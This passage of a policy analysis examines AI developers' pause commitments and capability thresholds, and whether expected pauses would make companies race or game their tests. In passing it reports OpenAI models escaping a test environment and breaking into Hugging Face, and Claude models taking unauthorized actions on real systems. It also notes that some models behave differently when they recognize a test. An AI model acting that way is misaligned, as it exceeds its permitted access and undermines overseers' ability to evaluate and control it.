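Some of the promises depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened the exception to its own promise. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

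If Anthropic was close to a threshold without the required safeguards and a careless rival was just as close, the 2023 wording would have required it to stop in all but the most extreme cases, while the 2024 wording allowed it to continue. The 2024 promise to pause was therefore firm only when no careless rival was near, which is when a company has the least to lose by pausing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind added similar qualifications in 2025. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

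Anthropic's promise came closest to being tested in May 2025, when the company switched on its third level of safeguards. These are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons, and they include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic switched them on as a precaution because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. It did not have to consider a pause, because the safeguards were ready.

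Anthropic later used biology to explain why it could not tell whether the risk was high or low. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

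### How Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company kept its existing safeguards but separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved many of the stronger measures, including protection against the theft of models by hostile governments, into the second group, and dropped the implied promise to pause.

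The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's main reason, which was a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without any, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

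Anthropic gave other reasons too. Ambiguous test results made it hard to convince outsiders that a threshold mattered, US politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. It cited the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had judged that protecting models against the most capable national hacking agencies was "currently not possible".

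The collective-action argument is strongest when the pause would be long and careless rivals are close behind, and much weaker for a pause of a few weeks or a company with a large lead. It also depends on the company that pauses being more careful than the ones that would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, which might have pushed governments and other companies to solve the problem Anthropic describes.

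Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or at least of having let people think the promise was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

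Both sides can quote the old policy, because it opened with a public commitment but contained an exception in case rivals were careless. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had publicly declared that any model required a pause, so "withdrew" is more accurate than "violated". That distinction is little comfort to people who had relied on the promise, since they wanted it to hold precisely when pausing would be expensive.

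Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and because other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after studying the replacement, which requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

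They also wrote that they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If people inside the industry shared that view, they had little reason to rush toward the old threshold or hold back from it, even while the promise was in force.

### What the current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current version on the company's policy page on 2 December 2026. It commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February.

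In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Losing the lead could therefore end the pause before the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed a year to build them, a rival would be close enough after perhaps six months for the commitment to lapse, with half the work still to do.

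In the second situation, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when a rival with weak safeguards is just behind, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it has written that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement requires it to.

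OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Only the Critical threshold can interrupt training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that threshold.

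In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Unlike a circuit breaker, such a requirement would apply whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI was still working out how to turn the idea into rules.

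### What the law requires

No current law in the United States or the European Union names a level of ability at which a developer must stop training.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a threshold-triggered pause. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and the companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this power covers sales rather than training.

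California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its own. A company that put a promise to pause in its framework could therefore be fined for breaking it. The company could still remove the promise later if it published the change and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act also centers on published frameworks. Anthropic meets these duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily the text a state would enforce.

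The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the accord does not require anyone to stop if a model crosses one.

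The US Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the episode.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days and was the closest thing so far to a halt imposed from outside. But it only affected access to finished models, and an official ordered it without a preset trigger. It was more like the halts that New York Stock Exchange officials used to call at their discretion than like a circuit breaker. A developer can't measure how close it is to such a decision, so it has little to rush toward or stay below.

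An industry-wide trigger is still only a proposal. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later that summer, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

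A developer can support slowing down without supporting a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposed legislation that would include limits on speed.

### What actually stopped in 2026

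Both companies interrupted some of their own work in the second half of 2026, for different reasons.

| What stopped | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems |
| OpenAI: work on a model called Astra that lacked new security controls | From 7 August, with many tasks still paused on 18 August | Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold |
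| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Both of the above |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Claude models had taken unauthorized actions |
| Anthropic: general release of its next model | At least six weeks, from 30 November | Safeguards had to catch up |

Only the Astra case clearly involved a capability threshold. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios wrote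 in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI was stricter than its promise in acting when it only suspected that Astra was over the threshold, but it did not stop developing the model. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. This partial pause fell short of the framework if it required a full pause, as Fortune's description suggests, but was enough if the framework required only adequate safeguards during development.

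On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI therefore never publicly said that it had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards.

The other stoppages make it hard to say how much the threshold mattered. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI gave both this incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but in September it linked the two-week training pause to the incident alone.

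That summer, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did not tie the pause to any capability threshold. If an incident alone was enough to make Anthropic stop this kind of training, OpenAI might have stopped much of its own without the Critical threshold. The comparison is loose, because the incidents differed and both companies were under pressure from their own employees.

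Outsiders learned about Anthropic's pause only afterwards. In mid-August the company maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop some work. Anthropic published its own account of the pause on 31 August. Given the dates, some of its training was probably already on hold when it appeared not to have paused. Developers may have paused at other times without announcing it.

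The most recent stoppage affects release rather than training. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making safety measures keep pace with development. The delay ends with a review and, like a trading halt, has a set length, but Anthropic chose when to start it.

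Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A magnet effect also requires predictability, so the ad hoc pauses of 2026 are little evidence of how developers would behave before a stop they could see coming.

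On the public record, a capability threshold has interrupted a developer's training only once, and that interruption did not stop all of the company's advanced training. No company has had to stop training because a rival's model crossed a threshold.

That leaves almost nothing to study the way economists study markets. Clapham had data on thousands of volatility interruptions, and even China's short-lived circuit breaker left detailed price records. For Astra, the public has no record of how fast OpenAI was working as the model neared the threshold, or of whether the threshold changed the company's plans. OpenAI's account suggests it had little time to change them, since the decisive test results arrived over a few days. There is also no comparable model that reached the same ability at a company without the rule. For now, any claim that developers rush toward thresholds or hold back from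 them has to rest on their incentives and on what they say about their decisions.

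## Would AI developers race to a threshold?

Just as a trader might sell before a halt, an AI developer who expects a pause might speed up beforehand, so as to enter it in a better position. This is racing to the threshold, and the argument for it has four premises:

- Developers can see the pause coming.
- The pause stops their rivals too.
- Entering the pause further ahead is worth something.
- Developers can bring work forward.

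AI companies already compete to be first. In this section, "racing to the threshold" means only any extra speed that comes from expecting a pause.

### A small model of the choice

Under an industry-wide trigger, bringing work forward by a month pays if

p × V > C

Here p is the chance that the pause comes, V is the extra value of holding one more month's progress through it, and C is the cost of hurrying. That cost might include overtime, skipped tests, and computing power taken from paying customers. It leaves out the ordinary benefit of finishing a month earlier, which the developer would get even without a pause.

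If V is 10 and C is 4, hurrying is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.4. If p is 0.3, the developer would give up 4 to gain an average of 3.

Even an unlikely pause could make a developer hurry a little, because the developer can choose to save less than a month. Suppose that saving twice as much time costs four times as much, since people make the easiest savings first. If p is 0.2, saving a whole month costs 4 and gains only 2, but saving a week costs about 0.25 and gains about 0.5. If developers do race, they may make many small speed-ups that outsiders would struggle to notice.

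A trigger tied to a developer's own model reverses the incentive to race. If a developer would gain 6 from a better model but lose 10 by falling behind during the pause, it does better to delay crossing the threshold or to keep quiet about having crossed it. It would cross willingly only if it would lose less than 6 from the pause. Delay serves the rule's purpose if the company is slowing down until its safeguards are ready, but keeping quiet about a crossing defeats that purpose.

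### Can developers see a pause coming?

No industry-wide trigger exists yet, so p is the chance that a government creates one and a model then trips it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects some official attempt to control the speed of AI development in the near future, but thinks nobody knows what that would mean in practice. A developer who agrees has a vague worry about a pause, whereas theories of the magnet effect require an estimate of p that rises as the trigger gets closer.

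A law with a start date would give much clearer warning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal by Amodei for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. If Congress passed such a law to take effect in six months, a company might hurry to finish a model and use it for research before then. This race would lack the feedback of a magnet effect, because hurrying wouldn't bring the start date closer.

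Developers may get very little warning of a pause triggered by test results. OpenAI's decisive results on Astra arrived over a few days, and its rivals had no reason to know about them before the company's announcement. If Astra had triggered an industry-wide pause, the other developers would have had almost no time to prepare.

Developers might also doubt that a rule would stop them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes proposals under which a company must halt if auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Developers who expect approval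 have no reason to race to the threshold, so a rule could avoid causing a race simply because developers don't expect it to be enforced.

### A leader near the threshold and a laggard a year behind

Suppose the leading developer is three months from the threshold, a second developer is a year behind the leader, and both move at the same speed. When the leader crosses the threshold, the second developer will still be 12 months away from it. The pause's effect on this lead depends on what the second developer is allowed to do while the leader is paused.

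| What the laggard may do | Lead after a 9-month pause | Lead after an 18-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: everyone freezes in place | 12 months | 12 months |
| Work up to the threshold, but not past it | 3 months | None |
| Work without any limit | 3 months | The laggard is 6 months ahead |

A full freeze is the clearest example of an industry-wide trigger. The middle row could result from a law that caps every developer's models at the threshold, and the last row could result from a promise that only the leading developer has made.

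If the pause applies to everyone, both companies have a reason to hurry. A leader that saves a month crosses the threshold 13 months ahead instead of 12 and keeps that lead through the pause. A laggard that saves a month enters the pause 11 months behind. But only the leader's hurrying brings the pause closer, because the laggard's models are too weak to trigger it. The laggard could therefore race without causing a magnet effect.

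If the laggard can keep working up to the threshold, it has little reason to hurry beforehand. Whether the leader has reason to hurry depends on the length of the pause. With a nine-month pause, an extra month of lead leaves the leader four months ahead instead of three. With an 18-month pause, the extra month makes no difference because the laggard catches up either way. A pause that lets the laggard catch up fully therefore removes both the incentive to race and the leader's advantage.

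The same table shows who would want a pause to be triggered. A leader gains most from a freeze when its lead is large and shrinking. If the laggard were closing the gap by half a month every month, delaying the freeze by six months would shrink the leader's lead by three months. Under either of the other rules, the laggard would welcome the pause and the leader would want to avoid it.

This logic helps in judging a current dispute. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have called for limits on advanced AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei regulatory capture, meaning companies shaping the rules for their own benefit. A freeze would deserve that suspicion because it would protect whoever was ahead.

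Amodei's waiting period would first hold back the companies with the most capable models. A company a year behind could continue until its own model was capable enough for the rule to apply, so the leader would lose some of its advantage. The charge of capture may fit the plan's audits and risk assessments better, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It doesn't ask Anthropic to slow down alone and lose ground to its rivals. Amodei warns, though, that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Until governments provide that support, a company can't count on its rivals stopping.

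### What a lead is worth

A US rule would not bind Chinese developers, so the last row of the table applies to them. A pause could therefore shrink American companies' lead in research, but that lead is only one kind of advantage. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. American companies would still own their data centers after a pause. If Parrack is right, one more month of research before the pause adds relatively little, so V is small in a contest between countries.

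V could be larger between two American companies with similar amounts of computing power, because a company that lost its research lead would have less of a computing advantage to make up for it.

Even a large advantage in computing power shrinks if the leader pauses while algorithms improve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause that restricted research, but the estimate is still a reason to expect a month's head start to be worth less in a long pause than in a short one.

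A cautious company could hurry now to get far enough ahead that it can later slow down and work on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls slowing down in this way "burning a lead." But if several companies hurry for this reason, none of them gains much of a lead, and all of them reach dangerous abilities sooner.

### What formal models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

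A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and it chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays out of the race if

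s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 60% when the lead is 0.4 and 90% when it is 0.1.

This model doesn't include a pause, but its formula suggests a danger in pauses that let rivals catch up. In the earlier example, a nine-month pause cut the leader's advantage from 12 months to 3. If safety depends on the lead in this way, the leader would afterward take a quarter of the precautions it would have taken without the pause. The pause would need to produce much better safeguards to make up for that. A freeze avoids this problem but gives everyone more reason to hurry beforehand.

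Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows both capabilities, the chance rises to about 67%, because a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risks. Publishing how near each company is to a threshold could have a similar effect, though outsiders can hardly enforce a threshold without that information.

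The result depends on strong assumptions, especially that the first powerful AI decides everything and that each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model, so competition looks more dangerous than it would in a model where several companies can succeed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose either to pause and prioritize safety or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically valuable work. The model sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts. Each country's best choice depends on the size of the gap between them, how much the winner gains, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

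In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the countries are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely damaging. With a wider gap, the leader may prefer to pause while the other keeps racing, hoping to overtake. This makes a pause by one company hard to sustain. A mutual pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but their model does not always favor a pause.

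In Carlsmith's example, your country and another are each deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

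A developer who accepted those numbers would count the added danger as part of C, and might not hurry even if a pause were nearly certain. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also warns that some actors don't believe in the risks and will rush regardless. An expected pause may speed up the least cautious developers the most, because they see the least danger in hurrying.

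Neither formal model includes a threshold that everyone can see approaching, so neither tests whether developers would speed up before reaching one. The models show how much a lead is worth and when a pause can last, and both results depend heavily on how close the rivals are.

### How much faster could developers go?

A trader can sell everything in seconds, but an AI company that is already working as fast as it can has much less room to rush work through before a pause.

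Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of how an AI company might use its computing power. Research to make models more capable takes 64%, and serving customers takes 19%. If the company stopped serving customers, it could raise the research share to 83%, an increase of about 30%. Even if research sped up by the full 30%, the company would have to stop serving customers for more than three months to gain one extra month of progress. The actual gain would be smaller, because research also needs people, ideas and time to run experiments.

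There is far more room to slow down. Larsen and Dean propose shifting computing power away from this research and estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. A company expecting such a cap would stand to lose roughly three-quarters of its research computing power, but could do little in advance to make up for the loss.

Finishing one large project early may not help much either. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If starting early has a similarly small effect, beginning a training run six weeks sooner would gain only a few days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain inputs, but it suggests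 that a company would have to speed up its research as a whole to be much further ahead when a pause begins.

Precautions are the exception, because skipping a month of safety tests could save up to a month if the company would otherwise wait for the results. The easiest way to hurry may therefore be the most harmful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Moving computing power to capabilities research from safety and other unrelated research would add little, though, because that research uses only 4% of the total in the same illustrative breakdown.

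A company can also hurry a release more easily than a training run. If a finished model is waiting for its last checks, managers could release it within a week, whereas a training run takes months. When the warning is short, a rule that stops both is therefore more likely to cause an early release than rushed training.

### A few companies instead of thousands of traders

Few traders can cause a market-wide halt alone, so most treat the chance of one as outside their control. A leading AI developer, however, knows that its own next model may trip the trigger. In this it is like the large informed investors in Subrahmanyam's 1997 model of trading, who place smaller orders to avoid causing a halt. A developer has a similar reason to hold back under an own-model trigger, but under a freeze it might go ahead, because it can time the pause for when its lead is largest.

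With so few companies, one decision can also matter more than any general tendency. If the leader races, it will reach the threshold early even if four other developers don't race. Market studies mostly measure average behavior across many traders and halts, which is a poor guide to what one chief executive will do.

Traders who expect a halt can finish selling before anyone can object. AI development moves more slowly, so developers who can foresee a pause have months to respond to it, but their rivals and regulators have the same months to notice what they are doing.

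Being caught by a halt would also have different consequences for AI developers. In Chen and colleagues' model, the borrower sells before the market closes because being trapped could ruin them. A pause that stops every developer does not worsen any developer's position relative to its rivals. A developer that must stop while others continue has more to fear, but that gives it a reason to avoid the threshold instead of rushing toward it, so this kind of pause is the least likely to cause a race.

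### Has anyone hurried?

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has hurried training or a release because it expected a pause or a similar restriction. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. Because employees and companies began calling for a way to slow down in the same period, the acceleration could be mistaken for a rush to get ahead of a pause. Like momentum in a falling market, AI's contribution to its own development would speed up progress near a threshold even if nobody were reacting to the threshold.

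The clearest behavior on record is evidence against racing. OpenAI slowed down once it suspected that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, as the small model predicts when a developer's own model triggers the pause. However, the break-in at Hugging Face was also a reason to slow down.

Anthropic's recent decisions don't look like a race either. It delayed its next model the same week Amodei proposed legislation. A company trying to beat new rules would have released the model sooner. According to Lifland, Amodei also committed the company to an experimental 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though that is the company's own account.

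These are weak tests of the argument because no industry-wide pause was imminent, and because both companies were publicly calling for limits and would have looked insincere if they had raced. A better test would be how a company behaves when it opposes a pause but expects one anyway, especially if it is some way behind the leader.

Evidence is also lacking partly because developers rarely publish their training schedules, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had finished a project a week early because of a coming rule. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. If these disclosures began well before a pause, researchers could see whether companies moved computing power into capabilities research as the pause approached, and whether those closest to the threshold moved more than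 the rest.

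## Gaming an AI threshold: measuring, declaring and redefining

Anyone can check whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, but a capability threshold is usually a written description, and the company that would have to stop usually runs the tests and decides whether its own model fits that description. Traders have to trade to push a price to its limit, stay just short of it or distort the reading. An AI developer might get the same result by choosing a convenient test, interpreting an unclear result favorably or rewriting the threshold.

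Thresholds are often worded loosely enough to be gamed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that the policies did not define in measurable terms.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that this sentence, taken literally, already applied to many models. It decided that the literal reading missed the risk it cared about, judged that its new model had not crossed the threshold, and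 said it would probably change the wording. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

That may have been a sensible fix for a badly drafted sentence, but once the index has fallen 7%, a stock exchange cannot reinterpret its rule to exclude that fall.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity" when a company can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe but also cannot show that it is dangerous. Its example is biology, where quick tests no longer rule out danger and laboratory trials finish too late to settle the question.

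Passing a knowledge test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes several steps and all of them have to work. Suppose there were two steps, planning with a 50% chance of success and laboratory work with a 1% chance. The chance of completing both would be 0.5%, and a model that guaranteed successful planning would raise it only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues find that models score near the maximum on tests of planning knowledge, while their measured help with the whole process remains low and uncertain. They add that better design tools and laboratory automation are making the practical steps easier, so those steps may not remain such an obstacle.

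Anthropic's trials show how hard it is to tell how close a model is to a threshold. The company had decided in advance that a model doubling people's scores would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes any single result harder to trust.

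A developer could exploit this noise without falsifying anything. Suppose a model's true effect is 2.3, the limit is 2, and each trial has a standard error of 0.3. One trial has a 16% chance of falling below the limit. If the developer runs two trials and relies on the lower result, the chance rises to 29%. If it has to average them, the chance falls to 8%. Fixing the limit beforehand, as Anthropic did, therefore removes only part of the opportunity to game the result. The developer also has to fix beforehand how many trials it will run and how it will combine them.

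### Pressure to say that a model is below the line

In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described the incentives under the old one. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for biological weapons or AI research, would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could do the company great damage with little public benefit. He reported "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

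Karnofsky gave this testimony while arguing for a policy change he had been pushing for about a year, and pressure on the company's judgment was one of the reasons for dropping the promise to pause. His account includes no particular test or decision that an outsider could check. But this is an awkward thing for an employee to admit about a company that judges its own models, which makes it believable that the pressure existed.

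The assurance that no call was unreasonable deserves less weight, because it reflects well on Anthropic and because people may not notice how pressure affects their judgment, especially when either answer can look reasonable.

Outside reviewers can help here, though they have examined only part of the record. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low. That conclusion could still be right, and Anthropic published the report alongside the new policy, when a promise to pause no longer depended on the conclusion. The review therefore neither confirms nor refutes Karnofsky's account of the earlier years.

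If the account is right, a developer whose own model triggers the pause can avoid it by withholding the declaration that the model has crossed the threshold, while still building at full speed. Markets have no equivalent, because a trader who wants to avoid a halt has to trade less.

### Rewriting the AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research several times. Williams and Freund describe the change in February 2026, Anterola and colleagues quote the April wording, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains the wording in force since July.

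| Policy version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | First level: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Second level: one that dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Progress at double the pace expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause |
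| 3.4, July 2026 | A similar doubling, now also compared with the fastest extended progress seen without such help; or a model that could replace all research staff at a competitive cost |

The February change removed the lower level, along with Anthropic's promise to write an "affirmative case" at that level explaining how it had made the risks acceptably low. The new threshold was close to the old second level, so Anthropic could now go further before its policy required a response.

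The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose AI progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 14 points a year in its fastest stretch, without much help from AI. Doubling the average gives a threshold of 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest rate gives 28. A year with 24 points of progress would cross the first threshold but not the second.

There are good reasons for such changes. It is hard to say whether a model matches an entry-level researcher when it is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A higher baseline also keeps a burst of progress caused by more computing power from being counted as AI improving itself. To show whether a change fixes a flawed definition or avoids triggering the threshold, Anthropic could apply the old and new definitions to the same data and publish both results. If the model was below both thresholds, the new definition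 made no difference at the time.

Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing what changed between recent versions, but readers also need the reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weaker standards without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

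The events that followed are evidence against evasion. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated from the private version's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

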